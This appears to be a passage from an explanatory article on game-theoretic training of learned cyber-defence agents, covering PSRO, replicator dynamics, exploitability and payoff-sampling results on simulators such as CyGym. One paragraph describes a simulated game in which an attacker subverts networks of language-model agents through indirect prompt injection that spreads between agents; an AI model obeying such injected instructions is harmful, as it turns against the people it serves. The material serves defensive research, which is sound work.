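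Reinforcement learning now looks for something better on each side. During this step the opponent's mixture stays fixed, so the learner doesn't face a moving target. Each training contest draws one opponent from the mixture. Say the new attacker learns to wait for quiet periods, and takes 4 from the mail guard and 8 from the web guard. Its average against the defenders' mixture is 7, which beats 5. The new defender, an all-round guard, loses 3 to the mail attacker and 5 to the web attacker, an average of 4. Both join the pools, and the simulator fills in the five new cells:

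| | Mail attacker | Web attacker | Patient attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mail guard | 2 | 8 | 4 |
| Web guard | 6 | 4 | 8 |
| All-round guard | 3 | 5 | 6 |

The new equilibrium gives the mail guard 20% and the all-round guard 80%. The attacker uses the web attack 40% of the time and the patient one 60%. The defender's loss rises to 5.6, but the old mixture would have lost 7 to the patient attacker. The web guard's share drops to zero, but it stays in the pool, so the solver can bring it back if a later attacker makes it useful.

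### The replicator equation as a solver

The solver can use evolutionary dynamics for the second step, running the replicator equation on the payoff table for a while and taking the resulting shares as the mixture. In the first table, as explained earlier, the shares would keep circling the equilibrium, so a solver that uses the plain equation should average them over time.

Lanctot and colleagues introduced projected replicator dynamics, a variant that keeps every policy's share at or above γ/(K + 1), where K + 1 is the number of policies in the pool and γ is a setting. If any share falls below this minimum after a small step, the solver moves to the nearest mixture in which every policy meets it. With γ = 0.15 and three policies, the minimum is 5%.

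The minimum matters for training because an attacker trained only against the new equilibrium would never face the web guard and might be helpless against it. Lanctot and colleagues argue that best responses to an exact equilibrium overfit because their training never includes situations that the equilibrium avoids. They also tried multiplicative weights with the same minimum. Wang and Wellman later proposed running the replicator equation but stopping early, once neither side could gain more than a set amount by switching to another policy in the table. Both methods produce mixtures that suit training better than deployment, since a deployed defender has no reason to keep using a policy that the solver would otherwise drop.

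Replicator dynamics is unlikely to be faster than an exact solver. Exact solvers can find an equilibrium of a zero-sum payoff table in polynomial time. For other tables the problem is PPAD-complete, which suggests that no efficient algorithm solves every case, but a table with a few dozen policies is usually easy. The reason to use replicator dynamics is therefore the spread of opponents it provides, though a designer could get a similar spread by blending an exact equilibrium with a uniform distribution over the policies.

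Fictitious play gives every earlier policy the same weight, so it doesn't need the payoff table and avoids most of the simulation. But obsolete policies count as much as the others, so in the example the next attacker would spend a third of its training against the web guard. At the other extreme, iterated best response trains only against the latest opponent.

*PoolFlip* compares several such rules in a game where two players fight over one resource and neither sees when the other takes it. Over 100 steps, a player gains 1 point for each step they hold the resource, and loses 2 points each time they take it and 1 each time they check who holds it. The defenders trained against five scripted attackers.

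| How the defender trained | Average reward | Reward against its worst attacker |
|---|---|---|
| A separate specialist for each attacker | 40.0 | 23.7 |
| Extra practice where it struggles to hold the resource | 31.1 | 16.4 |
| Extra practice where it trails the specialist most | 28.9 | 22.2 |
| Equal practice | 25.8 | 9.3 |
| One attacker after another | 23.2 | 9.2 |
| No training (best scripted defender) | 13.8 | −4.9 |

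The paper emphasises the average of 31.1, but a defender who expects attackers to look for its weak spot would prefer the rule that averaged 28.9. On new variants of the scripted attackers, the paper's method averaged about 32, compared with 14 for a defender trained on one attacker after another. Some of these attackers checked whether they still held the resource and reacted if they had lost it, but none learned. None of the training rules computed an equilibrium either, so the experiment is better evidence for practising against a weighted pool than for the full PSRO loop.

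### Exploitability

A player's regret is what it could gain by switching to a best response while the other player's strategy stays fixed. Exploitability is the sum of the two players' regrets in some papers and the larger of the two in others. In the first round of the example, the attacker could gain 2 and the defender 1, so the exploitability is 3 by the first definition and 2 by the second. Exploitability is zero at a Nash equilibrium of the full game.

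Reward against a fixed attacker can be badly misleading. The mail guard loses only 2 to the mail attacker, the best figure in the table, but an attacker who notices this defence can switch to the web server and inflict a loss of 8. Rice and colleagues found the same weakness in tests on CAGE Challenge 4, where the defenders' losses rose about sixfold when the attacker's behaviour changed.

Exploitability bounds how much more the attacker can gain, which may differ from how much more the defender can lose when the game isn't zero-sum. A criminal who switches from stealing files to wiping disks might earn nothing extra and still ruin the victim. In such games, an operator should also report the defender's loss against the most damaging attacker found.

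Measuring exploitability is the difficult part because it requires finding the best response. A trained attacker only approximates that response, so the measured exploitability is a lower bound. Bighashdel and colleagues report the term "resource-bounded Nash equilibrium" for a mixture that no available training run could beat.

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Cyber Operations*, Palmer, Parry and colleagues (2024) list exploitability as one of three open problems for learned cyber defence, alongside the huge numbers of states and actions. Palmer, Swaby and colleagues (2025) then applied the double oracle algorithm to learned defensive agents in *An Empirical Game-Theoretic Analysis of Autonomous Cyber-Defence Agents*. Training a best response in every round takes a lot of computation, so they speed it up with potential-based reward shaping, which rewards intermediate progress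 without changing the best policy. They also let several learning methods contribute policies to the same pool, which allows them to compare the methods as well as combine them.

*AI vs. AI* (Miles, 2024), a poster by one of the co-authors, gives figures for this approach, which BAE Systems developed. In CAGE Challenge 2, the defenders' exploitability fell from 39.52 to −12.50 against attackers trained with PPO. In PrimAITE, another simulator, it fell from 0.01938 to 0.0036 against attackers produced by a genetic algorithm. The simulators score contests in different units, so only the direction of change is comparable.

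True exploitability can't be negative, because an attacker can always keep its current policy. The −12.50 means the newly trained attacker did worse than the ones already in the pool. Miles counts this as the desired outcome. A strong defence could well have caused it, but the attacker could also have needed more training. Training the attacker for longer, with several methods, would help to distinguish these explanations.

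### Scaling to 10,000 devices

In *CyGym*, each action pairs a device with an operation to perform on it, so the number of possible actions grows with the network. In *A Scalable Approach to Solving Simulation-Based Network Security Games*, Lanier and Vorobeychik (2026) add a filter in front of the reinforcement learner that trains best responses.

The filter scores each device using its number of connections, whether the player can see it, whether the attacker controls it, and a learned summary of the network's state. The learner may act only on the highest-scoring devices. The number of these devices grows with the logarithm of the network's size, from one in a network of 10 to four in a network of 10,000. The filter learns from the rewards that follow its selections, so devices that often accompany good results score higher. The program also stores its estimates of each action's value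 and reuses them until something changes on or near the device.

Filtering can discard the best action. Lanier and Vorobeychik prove that if the best remaining action is always within Δ of the best overall, the total loss is at most Δ/(1 − discount factor). With their discount factor of 0.99, this bound is 100Δ, so small mistakes can add up. The proof does not account for errors in the learned values or the stored estimates.

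The experiments used a scenario based on Volt Typhoon, a state-sponsored campaign that has been compromising critical infrastructure in the United States since at least 2021. Each double oracle run lasted 10 to 15 rounds, and the results average two random starting points. They show the average utility per device at the computed equilibrium:

| Devices | With filter | Same learner, no filter | Best other method |
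|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 51.52 | 24.88 | 50.01 |
| 50 | 2.97 | 0.008 | 2.27 |
| 100 | 1.50 | 0.996 | 0.96 |
| 1,000 | 0.140 | 0.070 | 0.070 |
| 10,000 | 0.010 | 0.006 | 0.007 |

The filtered learner came first at every network size, although its lead at 10 devices was far smaller than the error margin of about 23. Memory use stayed near 1.4 gigabytes, which is useful because the method must be able to run on large networks to defend them.

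The utilities are much less clear as evidence about defence. The measure averages the attacker's and defender's payoffs, so it can rise because attackers are doing better. The paper also describes the game as zero-sum, but this average would then always be zero. The positive figures imply that the simulated game is general-sum, as CyGym normally is. Lanier and Vorobeychik don't report exploitability. They show that the equilibrium payoff levels off after about three rounds on 1,000 devices, but it can do so while a damaging attack remains undiscovered.

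### Choosing which pairings to simulate

With k policies on each side, the table has k² cells, and adding one policy to each side adds 2k + 1 more. Each cell needs repeated contests to average out chance. Two pools of 14 policies have 196 pairings, so even four contests per pairing makes 784 contests. Four is very few, given that two identical copies of KEEP could differ by 15 points after 100 contests.

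Some cells don't affect the equilibrium, though. In the three-by-three example, neither side plays the web guard or the mail attacker at equilibrium, so the payoff where those two meet could take any value. The other eight cells matter because they determine whether a player would gain by switching.

Lanier, Farmer and Vorobeychik (2026), in *Efficient Nash Equilibrium Computation for Cybersecurity Games*, a study from September, turn this into a method called regret-weighted payoff sampling. If pools of n_D defenders and n_A attackers have an equilibrium that uses s_D and s_A of them, the number of relevant cells is

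n_D·s_A + n_A·s_D − s_D·s_A

For the example, this is 6 + 6 − 4 = 8 cells. For pools of 21 policies, it is 80 of 441 cells if each side mixes two policies, but 360 if each mixes twelve. The savings are therefore larger when the equilibrium uses fewer policies.

Nobody knows the equilibrium before filling in the table, so the method has to estimate it:

1. Describe each policy by a short list of numbers, such as its typical actions in a sample of situations.
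2. Train three small neural networks on all the payoffs measured so far, and use them to predict the rest.
3. Solve many versions of the partly predicted table, and average each policy's share across them.
4. Score each unmeasured cell by the defender's share × the attacker's share × the disagreement among the three predictions.
5. Simulate the cells with the highest scores, but choose 15% of the time at random.

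The random choices reduce the risk of treating two policies as identical because they act the same way in the sampled situations, even though they behave differently elsewhere. Later PSRO rounds reuse the measured payoffs, so the predictions improve as the pools grow.

Lanier and colleagues first tested the method on synthetic games, with 12 rounds of PSRO and 16 random starting points. In one game each policy has a hidden strength. In the other, Colonel Blotto, players divide soldiers between battlefields. The figures are final exploitability as a fraction of the payoff range:

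| Method | Contests simulated | Hidden strength | Colonel Blotto |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regret-weighted sampling | 256 | 0.024 | 0.082 |
| Minimum-regret-first search, an older method | 256 | 0.091 | 0.222 |
| Random cells | 256 | 0.113 | 0.293 |
| Every cell | 784 | 0.036 | 0.045 |

The method clearly beat the others on the same budget. Simulating every cell still worked better for Colonel Blotto, where the equilibrium mixes many policies, but in the hidden-strength game the difference between the method and full simulation was not statistically significant. Predicting the missing payoffs accounted for 62% of the gain over random sampling, and choosing better cells to simulate accounted for the rest.

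Fictitious play solved these tables by having each side repeatedly choose a best response to the other's average play so far. On Colonel Blotto, its average error was 0.008, and raising the number of steps from 400 to 20,000 did not eliminate the error.

### Results on CyGym and networks of language-model agents

The tests on cyber simulators were smaller. The CyGym test used six policies per side and started with the payoffs for five on each side, which left 11 cells of the payoff matrix to choose from. Regret-weighted sampling reached its lowest exploitability after evaluating one cell, while random sampling and minimum-regret-first search needed most of the cells. A version that kept the predictions but picked cells at random did almost as well, so most of the gain came from the predictions.

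The other simulator, the Agentic Network Security Game, extends CyGym to networks of language-model agents. The attacker subverts agents with indirect prompt injection, and a subverted agent can pass the injected instructions on to others. The defender can audit an agent, prompt it again, reset it or cut its connections. The attacker can't see resets, so it must probe agents to learn which it still controls. The game represents each agent only by its mode, benign or malicious, and the age of its context, so it doesn't model how a particular language model would respond to a particular injection.

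Here each side had seven policies, and 13 cells were unmeasured. The full method reached its lowest exploitability after one new measurement, whereas the version that picked cells at random needed four. On a third simulator, Cyberwheel, chance variation hid the differences between policies, and the method had no advantage.

All three simulator tests measured exploitability within a fixed pool. They show that the method can solve a small table with little computation, but a stronger attacker outside the pool could still exploit the resulting defence.

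### How much the tighter error bounds certify

An equilibrium of an estimated payoff table is only approximately an equilibrium of the true one. The standard bound on its exploitability is twice the largest payoff error in the table. If the estimated payoff for the web guard against the mail attacker were off by 3, the bound would be 6, even if every other payoff were off by at most 0.1.

Lanier and colleagues instead weight each error by how often the opponent plays the policy it involves. In the example, the large error gets no weight, and the bound falls to 0.2. They tighten the bound further by counting only harmful errors, which make a switch look worse than it is or the equilibrium look better. Over 240 runs on synthetic games, their bound averaged a quarter of the standard one. In the median run, it overestimated the true exploitability by a factor of 2.3, compared with 11.4 for the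 standard bound.

These bounds can't certify a real defence, because calculating them requires the true payoffs. The paper's conclusion says they don't need the true payoffs, but its analysis calls them diagnostics. A separate certificate needs only simulated payoffs, but it is very loose. Its average upper bound on exploitability ranged from about 0.52 to 0.94 across the games, while the true averages ranged from 0.017 to 0.062. Certifying a bound of 0.05 in the easier games would take 408 contests per relevant cell, or 32,640 in total, about 18 times as many as simulating the whole table at four contests per cell.

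### From the simulator to a live network

PSRO with exact best responses eventually reaches an equilibrium in a finite game, but this can take many rounds. In rock-paper-scissors, it has to add every strategy. Bighashdel and colleagues cite a proof that the double oracle algorithm needs exponentially many rounds in some games with hidden information. Exploitability can rise from round to round until the last one, so a designer who stops early should keep the least exploitable mixture found so far, which may not be the latest.

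In training, a defender using a mixture draws one policy per contest and keeps it until the end. A contest on a live network has no obvious end, and an attacker who watches for long enough could work out which policy is running and respond to it. Redrawing the policy regularly would limit the damage, but the simulated payoffs don't cover a defender that changes policy during an attack.

The simulator also determines which attacks the loop can discover. CyGym represents zero-day exploits by giving both sides the same probability distribution over possible exploits and telling only the attacker which exploits it has. The defender can prepare for whichever of these exploits the attacker has, but further training in the simulator will not prepare it for an exploit the distribution leaves out.
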